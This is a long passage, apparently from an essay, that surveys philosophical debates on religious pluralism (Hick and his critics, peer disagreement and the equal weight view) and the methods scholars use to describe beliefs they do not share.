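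Hick's theory also requires adjusting the Qur'an's claim to finality. Hick could accept that Muhammad encountered the Real in the form of Allah, but not that God then ended prophecy and required everyone born afterward to follow Muhammad's message. Dastmalchian (2014), in *Hick's Theory of Religion and the Traditional Islamic Narrative*, identifies two features of the theory that change the Muslim account: it works from the bottom up, and its ultimate reality is beyond personality. Muslims traditionally hold that God chose a messenger and sent him a book, whereas in Hick's account people respond to the Real through the concepts of their culture. Dastmalchian suggests how a Muslim might reconcile the two, but no reconciliation would be needed if Hick were only describing Islam.

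Hick treated whether Jesus died on the cross as an ordinary historical question, so he did not interpret every religious statement as myth.

### The blind men and the elephant

Pluralists often explain their view with an Indian parable. The best-known early version is in the *Udana*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings. A king gathers men born blind and has each of them touch part of an elephant. The man who feels the head says an elephant is like a jar, the man who feels the leg says a pillar, and the man who feels the tail says a pestle. They start hitting each other, which delights the king.

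In the parable of the blind men and the elephant, Lesslie Newbigin, an English missionary who became a bishop in South India, pointed out that the king knows there is a single elephant only because he isn't blind. Someone who tells the story to show that no religion has the whole truth is therefore claiming to see what believers cannot. The parable's earliest famous use was not pluralist. In the *Udana*, the Buddha openly makes the same kind of claim for himself, using the parable to describe quarrelling teachers from other schools as not knowing the truth as he does.

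D'Costa asked how Hick knew that the Real was beyond all description. Hick replied that he did not know it, but was offering a hypothesis to explain why such different religions seemed to change people equally well. He said he had never claimed to see the elephant. In the parable, he is another blind man, who has listened to the others and suggests that they may all be touching the same animal.

This clears Hick of claiming special knowledge, but it does not help someone who tells the parable of the blind men and the elephant as though it settled the matter. The men's reports would also fit a room containing a jar, a pillar and a pestle, and the listener rules this out only because the storyteller has mentioned an elephant.

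The parable doesn't fit Hick's later theory very well either. The blind men are right about the parts they touch, since an elephant's leg is something like a pillar, but Hick held that descriptions such as "loving" and "wise" are not literally true of any part of the Real.

### Is pluralism a kind of exclusivism?

In *The Impossibility of a Pluralist View of Religions*, D'Costa (1996) argued that pluralism is always logically a form of exclusivism and that "nothing called pluralism really exists." D'Costa reasoned that pluralists and exclusivists both exclude whatever fails their criterion of truth, though their criteria differ. D'Costa concluded that pluralists have no grounds for looking down on exclusivists, and that both should work on justifying their claims.

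Hick answered that by this standard a football umpire who calls a foul is an exclusivist, and so is anyone who says it is raining. The word would then apply to every assertion and could not distinguish between them. He also argued that the two positions are of different logical kinds, because an exclusivist makes a commitment of faith while a pluralist proposes a philosophical theory about how the religions are related. On his account, pluralists invite people who disagree to offer a better explanation, rather than threatening them with damnation.

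Hick is right about the word, since people need separate names for the two beliefs. But D'Costa's point about the high ground still holds. In his reply, Hick concedes that his theory "denies an aspect of the self-understanding of each faith", its belief that it alone has the fully authentic revelation or enlightenment. He adds that D'Costa has no right to complain, since D'Costa contradicts every religion except his own. This is a good answer to a charge of arrogance, but it doesn't make pluralism neutral. Hick rejects every religion's claim to be the one true religion, while D'Costa rejects all of them except Christianity's, a logical difference that Hick himself called narrow.

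Calling pluralism a theory about religions instead of a rival religion does not make it neutral either, because religions also contain theories about religions. The Qur'an describes what God gave to Jews and Christians and how Muhammad's message relates to it, and Paul's letters discuss what becomes of the law of Moses after Christ. Hick's theory conflicts with these accounts because it covers the same subject.

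### Can anyone say anything about the Real?

Other critics focus on the Real itself. Hick wrote that nobody can speak literally about it as it is in itself. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues in *The Real* that if the word "tricycle" does not apply to the Real, then the Real is not a tricycle, and "not a tricycle" literally applies to it.

Hick answered this by distinguishing formal properties from substantial ones. We learn nothing about what a thing is like from its formal properties, such as being something that a word can refer to. Goodness, power and knowledge are substantial properties. Hick held that only our substantial concepts fail to apply to the Real, and that we can also say what it is not, for example that it is not finite. He found precedents in Christian and other traditions, though Plantinga disputes one of them. Hick cited John Calvin as teaching that we do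 not know God's essence, but Calvin described that essence as infinite and spiritual, and clearly believed that God is wise and loving.

Given this distinction, Plantinga accepts in *Coherent?* that the theory is not obviously incoherent. For all we know, there could be something whose positive properties, apart from the formal ones, are all beyond our grasp. He then asks how worshippers could refer to it. Suppose Plantinga writes to a stranger, falsely claiming to be a brilliant tennis player with a Nobel Prize in economics. A stranger who believes all of this can still refer to Plantinga as the person who sent the letter. Christians might likewise be talking about the Real while being wrong about nearly everything they say of it. But the stranger relies on the letter to refer to Plantinga, and Christians would similarly need some contact with the Real. The Real would then have the property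 of being experienced by human beings, and probably the property of causing those experiences, and neither is merely formal or negative. Insole (2000), in *Why John Hick cannot, and should not, stay out of the jam pot*, also argues that many of the properties Hick classed as formal are substantial.

The American philosopher William Rowe argued in *Religious pluralism* (1999) that the Real must have one of each pair of contradictory properties, so it must be either personal or not personal. Hick replied that some concepts do not apply to some things at all, and that it would be silly to ask whether a molecule is clever or stupid. A molecule is neither, because it has no mind, but it follows that it is not clever. Likewise, if the concept of a person does not apply to the Real, then the Real is not a person. Most Muslims, Jews and Christians would see that as a denial of what they believe about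 God.

These are problems of logic, and Hick could deal with most of them by granting that the Real has a few more properties. Plantinga also asks a harder question. If the Real is not good or loving, why should people who become more loving be closer to it than people who become more cruel? In a 2000 article responding to Rowe and Insole, Hick appealed to Pseudo-Dionysius, an early Christian mystic who thought that the Bible's language about God is metaphorical and serves to draw people toward him. That explains how a false description might be useful, but not how we can tell which descriptions draw people in the right direction.

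In his reply to D'Costa, Hick took his moral standard from the religions themselves. Hindus, Jews, Buddhists, Christians and Muslims all teach some form of the Golden Rule, and he treated their agreement as a basic moral insight. This gives him a reason to prefer love to cruelty, but it means trusting the religions about how to respond to the Real while rejecting most of what they say about it. Someone who already shares Hick's faith that religious experience puts people in touch with something real may accept this, but an atheist has little reason to. A Muslim faces a different problem, since all but one of the Qur'an's chapters open by naming God as merciful, and Hick's theory does not allow this to be literally true of ultimate reality.

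### Do religions seek the same thing?

The American Baptist theologian S. Mark Heim complained that Hick was not pluralist enough, because Hick allowed many ways of reaching salvation but only one kind of salvation. In *Salvations* (1995), Heim argued that religions aim at different ends, and that more than one of these ends may be real. A Buddhist who seeks nirvana may attain nirvana, and a Christian who seeks communion with God may attain that. Each would be right that their own religion is the only way to reach its end, because other religions aim at different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Heim among "radical" pluralists, who think that the differences between religions are irreducible and deserve more attention than what they have in common.

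One reply comes from Hick, who regarded nirvana and communion with God as two cultures' versions of the same change, from self-centredness to Reality-centredness. That description fits both, but it leaves out how their hopes for what follows death differ. Christian and Theravada saints may behave in similar ways, but Christians hope for eternal life with God, while Theravada Buddhists seek release from rebirth and deny that there is a permanent self.

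Heim also has to explain what sort of universe could have room for all these ends. In *The Depth of the Riches* (2001), he gave a Christian explanation that traced them to different aspects of God's life as a Trinity, and he considered communion with the Trinity the fullest of these ends. A Buddhist who attains nirvana would then be enjoying one aspect of the Christian God, which is not how Buddhists see it. Heim shows that saying all religions seek the same thing is an additional claim that needs its own defense, but he does not provide a neutral alternative.

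Such a view is also hard to maintain. Gresham College's lecture *The Mountain has Many Paths*, which criticizes pluralists who do not take religious difference seriously enough, explores the idea that the paths all lead "somewhere different – but wonderful". The speaker says that people involved in interfaith dialogue find this idea very difficult to sustain.

### Two Muslim philosophers

Christian critics of Hick mostly write about doctrine, but Muhammad Legenhausen, an American convert to Islam who teaches in Iran, is at least as concerned about law. In *A Muslim's Proposal*, he calls Hick's pluralism "reductive" because it places the value of religions in what they share. Jews and Muslims follow religious law because they believe that God commanded it. If the law is only one culture's response to an indescribable reality, then circumcision is a local custom, and it is hard to see why anyone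 should feel bound by it. Legenhausen also brings up Abraham, who smashed his people's idols. If monotheism and polytheism are two ways of picturing the same Real, Abraham had little reason to do so.

Legenhausen thinks that pluralism excludes some religious beliefs under the "guise of neutrality". Hick reinterprets most doctrines so that they no longer conflict, but he rejects the doctrine that one religion is uniquely true, however important it is to the people who hold it. Legenhausen finds the same partiality in Hick's moral standards, which he regards as those of modern Western liberalism. For example, Hick wrote that treating seventh-century Arabian laws as permanent divine commands had hindered the development of more humane punishments in Muslim countries. Agreeing with Hick about this, as many readers will, means taking a position on Islamic law.

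Legenhausen nevertheless calls himself a "non-reductive" pluralist. Like Ibn Kathir, he believes that God revealed several religions in succession and now requires everyone to follow Muhammad. In his view, people who choose another religion are making a mistake, but God may still save them by grace, and Muslims should presume the mistake is honest. By the definitions used here, he is closer to an inclusivist.

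The Iranian-born philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr, also a Muslim, defends a view much closer to Hick's. Nasr is one of the perennialists, who hold that the great religions differ in their outward doctrines and rites but share an inner wisdom, which their mystics reach. The best-known modern statement of this view is *The Transcendent Unity of Religions* (1948) by Frithjof Schuon, a Swiss-born writer who became a Muslim. Nasr and Hick compared their positions in a discussion for the *Islamic Quarterly*. Legenhausen reports that Hick began by noting their agreement about the truth of different religions.

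Hick and Nasr disagree about where the differences between religions come from. Hick thought that human cultures produced them, so believers may revise a doctrine that causes trouble. Nasr thinks that God gave each religion its form, so Muslims must keep all of Islamic law and Christians should not revise the doctrine of the incarnation to please their neighbors. He accepts the Qur'an's account of the afterlife and holds that other religions' accounts are also correct, each within its own spiritual world. This is closer to "true for Muslims" than anything in Hick, although Nasr supports it with a metaphysical theory, which most people who use the phrase don't have.

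Nasr's perennialism changes much less of a Muslim's daily religion than Hick's theory would, but it still conflicts with what most Muslim scholars have taught about other religions. Pluralists like to quote the Sufi poet Rumi, who wrote, "The lamps are different, but the Light is the same." Legenhausen replies that God gave humanity the lamps one after another, and that people have to follow the one assigned to their own age. He cites the Sufi Ibn 'Arabi, who compared Muhammad's religion to the sun and the earlier ones to stars, which still exist by day but are invisible. A summary of Islam that quoted only Rumi's line would leave out this disagreement among Muslims.

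### Revising a belief and reporting it

Plantinga, who defends exclusive religious belief, thinks Hick's theory would also be very hard to practice. Hick valued Christian doctrines because believing them makes people less selfish. But people become less selfish by believing that God loves them, and believing that "God loves us" is a helpful myth is unlikely to have the same effect. A Christian persuaded by Hick could see that the doctrines do other people good, but could no longer benefit from them in the same way.

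Hick could answer that some people do live by stories they don't take literally, and that a theory can be true even if it would be discouraging. He could respond similarly to the broader charge that he revises what believers mean. Copernicus told astronomers they were wrong about the sun, and he was right whether or not they agreed. Likewise, if there is a Real and Christians and Muslims have both misdescribed it, their objections do not make their descriptions accurate.

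A historian who wrote that Ptolemy taught that the Earth goes around the sun would be misreporting him, even though the Earth does go around the sun. Similarly, "Islam teaches that all religions are responses to one ultimate reality" would be a bad summary of Islam even if Hick's theory were correct. The objection that pluralism revises religions is not enough to refute pluralism, but it does succeed against anyone who presents pluralism as an account of what the religions themselves teach.

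### Listing religions and explaining them

Yandell's *Religious pluralism* distinguishes religious plurality, which is a fact, from religious pluralism, which is one interpretation of that fact. A chatbot that lists Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism as major world religions reports the plurality. Hick, Plantinga and Legenhausen could all accept the list. If the chatbot adds that the four religions point to the same reality, it takes a position that Plantinga and Legenhausen reject. Heim would also object if the chatbot means that all four lead to the same goal.

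The claim that these religions do not point to the same reality is just as contested as the claim that they do, so a writer who wants to avoid taking sides has to leave out both claims or attribute each to the people who hold it.

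## Does disagreement between religions make exclusive belief unreasonable?

A writer who rejects Hick's theory may still hesitate to report a religion's teachings without adding a caution. Informed, sincere people follow Islam, Christianity, Hinduism or no religion, and they cannot all be right. If none of them is entitled to certainty, a summary that repeats one group's certainty without comment might seem misleading. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such disagreement should make believers less confident.

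### The argument from peer disagreement

The American philosopher Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, describes teaching a class of undergraduates who disagreed about God and politely concluded that reasonable people can disagree. He came to think that they were wrong about this. Feldman calls people epistemic peers if they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information. Peers have shared their evidence once they have discussed a question fully and held nothing relevant back. For a Muslim and a Christian, the argument goes like this:

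1. The Muslim believes that Muhammad was a prophet and the Christian believes that he was not, so one of them is mistaken.
2. The two are peers and have shared their evidence.
3. Neither has any reason, apart from the disputed question itself, to think that the other is the one who made the mistake.
4. People in this position should suspend judgment.
5. The Muslim and the Christian should therefore both suspend judgment about whether Muhammad was a prophet.

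Feldman supports the fourth step with everyday cases. Two colleagues with equally good eyesight look out at a university quad, and one sees the dean while the other sees nobody. Once they learn that they disagree, neither can reasonably assume that the other's eyes are at fault. In another case, a detective has equally strong evidence against Lefty and Righty, and knows that only one of them is guilty. The detective should not just pick one. Feldman concludes that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude toward a claim, whether that is belief, disbelief or suspended judgment.

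In *Disagreement and Religion*, Benton retells an example from David Christensen, another American philosopher. Two friends split a restaurant bill and add a tip. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $48. If they are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, both should become less confident in their answers. The friend who got $43 cannot reason that $48 is wrong and so the other must have made a mistake, because that assumes the answer in dispute.

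Believers might object that some of their evidence is private. A Christian who has felt God's presence in prayer cannot give a Muslim that experience. Feldman replies that the Christian can still learn that the Muslim has had experiences too, and that "evidence of evidence is evidence." Benton shows that this principle has exceptions. Suppose you put an apple in a box and tell Joe, who knows that it holds an apple, a ball or some cheese, that it isn't the ball. Joe now has some evidence that the box contains cheese. You know he has this evidence, but it gives you no reason to suspect cheese, because you know you put an apple in the box. A Christian who really knew that Jesus rose from the dead might be in a similar position. But the Muslim also feels that he knows the truth.

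Feldman doesn't think we should suspend judgment in every dispute. He considers believers in astrology mistaken, and he leaves open which religious disputes are like that. He admits that the argument threatens his own atheism as much as anyone's faith.

### Two peers at 0.9 and 0.1

Philosophers often express confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a Muslim is 0.9 confident that Muhammad was a prophet and a Christian is 0.1 confident. According to the equal weight view, each should count a peer's opinion as much as their own. The simplest way to do this is to average the two numbers, (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, so both end up thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false.

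If the Muslim doubts that the Christian is a peer on this subject, the Muslim can give the Christian's opinion less weight. With weight *w* on the Muslim's own opinion, the new confidence is 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*).

| Weight the Muslim gives their own opinion | Muslim's new confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the Christian is a full peer) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 (the Christian's opinion counts for nothing) | 0.9 |

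If the Christian also puts a weight of 0.75 on their own opinion, the Christian moves only from 0.1 to 0.3. The two are closer but still disagree. The result depends almost entirely on the weights, and averaging gives no way to choose them.

The strength of the argument from disagreement also depends on how many rivals there are and how specific the claim is. Suppose a Muslim, a Christian, a Hindu and a Buddhist are each 0.9 confident that their own religion is the true one and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. If they average their opinions, each religion gets 0.25, so each person should think their own religion is probably not the true one. But Benton points out that broad agreement can support religious belief. If nine people believe in God but disagree about the details, and a tenth is an atheist, the disagreement over details is a poor reason for the nine to doubt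 that God exists. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a doctrine such as the Trinity than to doubt that some kind of God exists.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view can lead people to give up a correct judgment. If the evidence supports 0.9, and the Muslim weighed it properly while the Christian made a mistake, averaging would move the Muslim away from the right answer because of the Christian's mistake. Kelly thinks people should consider the original evidence as well as the disagreement, so the person who assessed the evidence correctly may be entitled to keep the belief, perhaps with slightly less confidence. Philosophers call views like this "steadfast."

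Kelly's view gives a believer little practical help, since the Muslim and the Christian each think they are the one who weighed the evidence properly. Many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, though, so anyone who accepts it should, by its own standard, become less confident that it is true.

### The accident of birth

A child born into a devout family in Pakistan will probably become a Muslim, and one born into a devout family in Mexico will probably become a Catholic. Hick (1997) argued in *The Epistemological Challenge of Religious Pluralism* that people should therefore be suspicious of religious beliefs they absorbed from the culture around them. He did not think that the accident of birth proves such beliefs false or unjustified. Some nine centuries earlier, al-Ghazali wrote that as a young man he saw Christian children grow up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and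 Muslim children Muslims. He stopped relying on inherited authority but did not give up Islam.

In *Pluralism* (1995), an essay defending religious exclusivism, Alvin Plantinga answered the argument that exclusive belief is unreasonable because it depends on where the believer was born. He wrote that if he had been born in Madagascar, he would have held different beliefs. For example, he would not have believed that he was born in Michigan. A pluralist born in Madagascar or medieval France probably wouldn't have been a pluralist either, but it does not follow that pluralists should abandon their view.

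Hick replied that people are usually raised as Christians or Muslims but seldom as pluralists, so the cases are too different to compare. *The sophistry of Alvin Plantinga* (2012), a critic's post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, makes the related argument that if upbringing explains most of the variation in religious belief, people who keep the faith they grew up with should be deeply suspicious of it.

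Plantinga is right that a belief can depend on where someone was born and still be reasonable. Living in Paris, for example, is a good way to learn where the Eiffel Tower is. The philosopher Katia Vavova calls an influence irrelevant only if it shaped a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Whether a Catholic upbringing in Mexico is irrelevant in this sense depends partly on whether God guides the Catholic Church, and Catholics and their critics disagree about that.

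Still, a Muslim in Pakistan can defend a Muslim upbringing in the same way, and the two upbringings cannot both be reliable guides where they conflict. A believer needs some other reason to trust one of them. Benton observes that this argument is weaker against someone who has seriously studied the alternatives, or changed religion after doing so, than against someone who never looked into them. The argument also applies to atheists raised in secular homes.

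### Plantinga on arrogance

Plantinga's essay mainly defends exclusivists against charges of arrogance and irrationality. He restated the defense in his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), in the sections *Pluralism* and *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*. His examples are his own beliefs that an all-powerful and perfectly good God created the world and that God provided a unique way of salvation through Christ. He adds that the second belief doesn't exclude people who never encountered Christianity.

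Plantinga counts people as exclusivists only if they know other religions well, have seen how intelligent and devout their followers can be, and have no argument that would convince those followers. Hick complained that this definition leaves out the crusades, the persecution of Jews and much ignorant abuse of other faiths. It does, but Plantinga is asking whether someone who avoids such wrongs is still at fault merely for holding an exclusive belief.

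Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of religion, thought disagreement between religions made exclusive belief unreasonable. He wrote that a morally sensitive person could not tell devout and intelligent people that they were totally wrong in thinking they knew God. Critics similarly charge exclusivists with irrationality for seeming to favor their own convictions over equally good ones merely because those convictions are theirs.

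Plantinga replies that the critics are in the same position as believers. A person can believe a claim, deny it or withhold judgment. Hick denied that Christian doctrines are literally true, so he too held views that many devout people reject and that he could not prove. A person who withholds judgment still thinks that withholding is the right response and that believers are responding wrongly. If it is arrogant to think you have a truth that others lack, then thinking you have an intellectual virtue that others lack seems arrogant too. The critic could also withhold judgment about whether believers are responding wrongly, but would then have no complaint against them.

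Plantinga also argues that the critics' principle is self-defeating. The principle says that nobody should believe a claim if they know that others reject it and cannot be persuaded. Many people reject this principle and will not be persuaded of it, so by its own standard nobody should believe it.

Plantinga's moral analogy is more persuasive. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and arranges for her husband to die in battle. Plantinga is sure that this was wrong. He knows that some people, including some he deeply respects, think that nothing is really right or wrong, and he has no argument that would change their minds. He doesn't think it is arrogant to keep his belief, and few readers will either. If he is right, disagreement with thoughtful people does not always oblige us to withhold judgment.

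This refutes a blanket rule, but it doesn't show that religious beliefs are exceptions to it. People who are certain that David did wrong usually think that those who deny it are missing something obvious. Feldman thinks this of someone who prizes cruelty, but he finds it hard to think it of thoughtful people on either side of the dispute over God. So a Christian who wants to use the analogy must explain what Muslims and atheists are missing.

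In *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*, Plantinga imagines that the police accuse him of stealing a flag. He had a motive and an opportunity, and the mayor claims to have seen him near the scene. But he clearly remembers spending the afternoon hiking alone near Mount Baker. He can't convince the police, but it's reasonable for him to keep believing he was hiking, because he has a source of information they lack. Christians typically think they have a special source too, either the inner testimony of the Holy Spirit or the teaching of a church that God protects from error. So they don't regard people who disagree with them as peers on this subject, though those people may be their superiors on many others.

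The police, however, know that people can usually remember where they spent the afternoon, even if they think this suspect is lying, whereas Muslims do not accept that the Holy Spirit assures Christians of the Trinity. Plantinga can answer that a source of knowledge doesn't stop working because other people fail to recognize it. He has also acknowledged that believers in other religions might be able to defend themselves in the same way. His argument defends thoughtful Christians and thoughtful Muslims equally well against the charge of arrogance, but it doesn't help an undecided person choose between the two religions. Hick accepted that Plantinga was entitled to his faith but complained that he had not addressed this problem.

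Plantinga concedes that learning about other religions can reduce a Christian's confidence, even so far that their belief no longer counts as knowledge. But he thinks reflection can also strengthen a belief. For example, someone who discovers that others regard a counselor's seduction of a client as a trivial offense may think it through and become more certain that it is seriously wrong.

### Alston on sitting tight

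The friends in the restaurant can settle their dispute with a calculator. William Alston, an American philosopher who defended religious experience as a basis for belief, thought it important that religion has nothing similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that religious diversity weakens the justification for a believer's views. But because nobody can say what a neutral test between Christianity and Islam would look like, he did not think it irrational to keep believing without passing one.

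Alston compared religions to different ways of understanding the physical world. Suppose one society described what it saw in Aristotle's terms and another in Descartes's, and both ways worked well. If neither society had an independent reason to prefer the other's way, each would do best to "sit tight" with the one it had mastered. Alston argued that a Christian whose practice makes sense of life should likewise keep to that practice.

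Hick objected that exclusive belief undermines Alston's defense of religious experience. Alston held that religious experience is generally a good basis for belief. But if only one religion is true, experience has led most religious people into false beliefs, and Christians must regard themselves as the lucky exception. Hick used this objection to argue for his own theory, but an atheist could use it to argue that religious experience is unreliable everywhere.

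Philip Quinn accepted that keeping one's beliefs unchanged is reasonable but denied that it is the only reasonable response. Believers may also conclude that culture has shaped everyone's picture of God, including their own, and revise their beliefs to reduce the conflict with other religions. On Quinn's view, two equally rational Christians could learn about Islam and respond differently.

### Who counts as a peer?

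Ruhmkorff argues in *The Equal Weight argument against religious exclusivism* that exclusivists can escape the argument only by rejecting the equal weight view. Plantinga denies that the people who disagree with him are his peers. This is hard to disprove because religions disagree about what makes someone a good judge of religious questions.

A philosopher may think that judging religious claims well takes skill with arguments. Some religions teach that people need a pure heart or selfless love to learn the truth about God. If they are right, a kind but uneducated nun could be better placed than a professor. Benton notes that no one can choose between these standards without taking a side in the dispute. The same problem arises when a friend has a mystical vision and converts. A sympathetic listener may treat the friend as a kind of expert, while a skeptic looks for a psychological explanation.

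*A Many-on-Many Model of Religious Peerhood* (2021) points out that philosophers usually ask whether two people regard each other as peers and then what they should believe, but have almost entirely neglected whether they *should* regard each other as peers. The answer may depend on who has the burden of proof. Plantinga thinks believers may deny that outsiders are peers until someone shows otherwise. His critics think believers must treat outsiders as peers until they can show that they themselves are better informed or more sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of religion side with the critics.

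Sharing evidence is also harder in religious disputes than in the restaurant example. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, argues that Feldman wrongly treats religious disputes like ordinary ones, in which people agree on most of the background. A Muslim and an atheist can read the same verse of the Qur'an and disagree about whether it is evidence of anything. Feldman answers that they can discuss their starting points too, and that each needs a reason to prefer their own. But they may not share a standard for judging those reasons.

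In 2024, Jennifer Jensen used this difference to propose that believers should give more weight to critics who share more of the beliefs underlying the disputed one. A Sunni Muslim would then have more reason to reconsider the finality of prophecy after talking to an Ahmadi, who also accepts the Qur'an, than after talking to an atheist. Jensen acknowledges that it can be hard to tell how far two people's beliefs overlap. If she is right, the number of religions in the world matters less than the four-way average implies, and arguments within a religion matter more.

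Mikael Stenmark, also writing in 2024, defended the more modest conclusion that believers who meet intelligent and honest critics must accept that they could be wrong, but that they have no general duty to reopen the question each time.

### A believer's confidence and a religion's teaching

Even if Feldman is right and the Muslim's confidence that Muhammad was the final prophet falls from 0.9 to 0.5, Sunni and Shia Islam still teach that he was. A writer who attributes this belief to Sunni and Shia Muslims is correct if they hold it, and disagreement from Christians and Bahá'ís is not evidence about whether they do.

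Disagreement does matter to a report when it concerns what the religion teaches. Ibn Kathir and Muhammad Asad read Qur'an 2:62 in incompatible ways, so a writer should hesitate before attributing to Islam a single view on the salvation of Jews and Christians. Similar caution applies when historians disagree about what an early Christian text meant.

The argument for suspending judgment does not support the claim that all religions are equally valid. Someone who suspends judgment about whether Jesus is the Son of God has no view on it, but Hick had one. Some informed people reject Hick's theory too, so the same argument would require his followers to suspend judgment about it. Feldman also rejects the idea that each belief is "true for" the person who holds it, for much the same reason as Harvey Siegel.

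A caveat about certainty can even contradict the religion being described. In 1870 the First Vatican Council taught that people can know with certainty that God exists by reasoning from the created world. A chatbot that wrote "Catholicism teaches that God exists, although this is something nobody can know" would be adding a philosophical opinion that the Catholic Church formally rejects. The opinion may be correct, and it would be relevant if the user had asked whether God exists, but it is not part of Catholic teaching.

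## How do scholars of religion describe beliefs they do not share?

A historian who lectures on the First Vatican Council has to describe what it taught about certainty, whether or not the historian agrees. Scholars of religion do this routinely, and they have argued about the method for more than a century. Most accept that a person can describe a belief accurately without sharing it, but they disagree about whether scholars should also explain the belief and about who gets to judge the description.

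### Setting aside the question of truth

In bracketing, a scholar sets aside whether a belief is true in order to describe it. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl made the practice famous as *epoché*, Greek for "suspension of judgment." Gerardus van der Leeuw, a Dutch theologian, brought the term into the study of religion with his *Phänomenologie der Religion* (1933). The encyclopedia article *Phenomenology of Religion* describes his rule that the scholar should record a religious phenomenon as "what appears into view" and try to understand it from within by imagining the experience.

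A scholar who brackets the question of whether a belief is true could write, "Peter told the council in Jerusalem that people can find salvation through no name but that of Jesus." The sentence leaves open whether Peter was right, but it keeps his claim that salvation comes only through Jesus.

Bracketing means that scholars set aside their own beliefs while describing the believer's. Overgaard (2015), in *How to do things with brackets*, makes this point about Husserl's philosophy, in which people describe their own experience. They suspend their beliefs about the world while reflecting, but only to describe an experience that may include those beliefs. Overgaard compares this to quoting a sentence, which doesn't require vouching for it but does require copying it correctly. A scholar who leaves out Peter's words "no name but" because nobody can verify them has bracketed Peter's belief by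 mistake.

William Brede Kristensen, a Norwegian who taught at Leiden, had a stricter rule that scholars should assume believers are completely right and treat the believers' own faith as the only religious reality. A scholar can follow this rule for Peter and then for the council that rejected his preaching, but not for both at once.

Van der Leeuw did not always keep to description. He wrote that in all religious experience a strange, "Wholly Other" power breaks into life, which is a theory about religion that reads like Christian theology. Some phenomenologists also look for the core of religion through free variation, collecting many examples and discarding whatever a religion could lack and still be a religion. The encyclopedia article mentions that monotheism might turn out to be inessential in this way. That may be correct about religion in general, but the oneness of God is essential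 to Islam. Because the procedure removes whatever varies between religions, it removes the claims on which they contradict each other.

Scholars who set aside the question of whether a belief is true may still classify it in terms taken from another religion. In Davidsen's interview *There Was No Dutch School of Phenomenology of Religion*, the Dutch scholar Jan Platvoet recalls that Pierre Daniël Chantepie de la Saussaye, who wrote a standard handbook in 1887, took terms familiar to Christian theologians, such as "prayer" and "sacrifice," and used them as headings for every religion. His successors added "taboo" and "mana" when they found something that did not fit.

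### Atheism and agnosticism as methods

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967) that a science of religion has to treat religion as something people produce, an approach he called "methodological atheism." Berger was a Lutheran and applied this rule only to his scholarship. Ahern (1989), in *Berger's Dual-Citizenship Approach to Religion*, finds that he was committed both to religious values and to keeping them out of his research. A scholar following Berger's rule might write, "The claim that only Jesus could save people bound converts to the church and kept them from also worshipping other gods."

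Ninian Smart, a British scholar who founded a pioneering department of religious studies at Lancaster, disliked the term "methodological atheism" because he thought it implied that scholars must deny that the objects of faith are real (Cox 2003, *Religion without God*). He proposed "methodological agnosticism" instead, under which scholars neither affirm nor deny that those objects are real. A scholar following Smart could write, "Peter's hearers disagreed about whether God had made Jesus the only savior, and the disagreement shaped how each side read the scriptures."

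Berger and Smart could both write that Paul, on the road to Damascus, believed the risen Jesus was speaking to him. Berger's rule requires the scholar to explain that belief without mentioning a risen Jesus, while Smart's allows the scholar to describe the belief and its effects without deciding what caused it.

Neither methodological atheism nor methodological agnosticism is as neutral as its defenders hoped. Cantrell (2016), in *Must a Scholar of Religion Be Methodologically Atheistic or Agnostic?*, argues that the first favors a secular worldview and that the second prevents scholars from giving good reasons to think that some religious experiences are delusions. Agnosticism also suits some claims better than others. Cox quotes the anthropologists Walter van Beek and Thomas Blakely, who define religion as human interaction with a "culturally postulated nonfalsifiable reality." God and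 ancestral spirits fit that definition, but the crucifixion does not, because it is a public event that historians can investigate. Nearly all of them conclude that it happened, which contradicts the usual Muslim reading of Qur'an 4:157, and no rule of method requires them to hide that disagreement.

Timothy Fitzgerald, another British scholar, suspects that Smart's agnosticism conceals a liberal theology. Smart noticed that nationalism, Marxism and sport have rituals, myths and communities, but he classed them as only similar to religion because they don't focus on the sacred. Fitzgerald replies that the sacred must then be what makes something a religion, and that scholars who define their field by its relation to something transcendent are doing theology. If he is right, students who learn that Christianity, Islam and Buddhism are all responses to "the sacred" are absorbing something close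 to Hick's theory as part of the definition of religion.

Cox finds this objection convincing and would instead define religion by the authority of inherited tradition. But it applies more to Smart's definition of religion than to his agnosticism, because a scholar can report what Peter told the council without supposing that Peter and a Buddhist monk were responding to the same thing.

### Insiders and outsiders

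Many scholars call an insider's description *emic* and an outsider's *etic*. An emic account uses the categories of the people it describes, and an etic account uses categories that an analyst brings in, often to compare one group with another. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in 1954 from "phonemic" and "phonetic." English speakers treat the *p* in "pin" and the *p* in "spin" as one sound, although only the first comes with a puff of air. In Hindi, that puff can distinguish one word from another. A phonetic description records the puff in both languages, while a phonemic description includes it only for Hindi. Pike thought the same distinction applied to the rest of human behavior.

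Jehovah's Witnesses commonly call their religion "the truth." An emic sentence about a convert might be "She came into the truth in 1990," and an etic one might be "She joined a millenarian Christian movement in 1990" ("millenarian" means that the movement expects the present world to end soon). An outsider who wrote the first sentence would be endorsing the religion. The second avoids this but omits the claim to truth that made the religion worth joining. A scholar can solve the problem by combining them: "In 1990 she joined the Jehovah's Witnesses, who call their religion 'the truth' and regard other churches as false."

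"Exclusivism" is an etic word too. Scholars can use it to compare the Council of Florence with Nichiren, but few believers would describe their own beliefs that way. Most would say they believe what God has revealed, or what the Buddha taught.

Insiders can be wrong about their own community. Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist, asked farmers in Kerala, in southern India, how their cattle died. They said they would never shorten a calf's life, because their Hindu principles forbade it. Yet male calves, which were of little use there, died at almost twice the rate of female ones, and Harris concluded that the farmers were letting them starve. The death rates gave him grounds to correct the farmers' account of what they did, but not their account of what their religion forbade.

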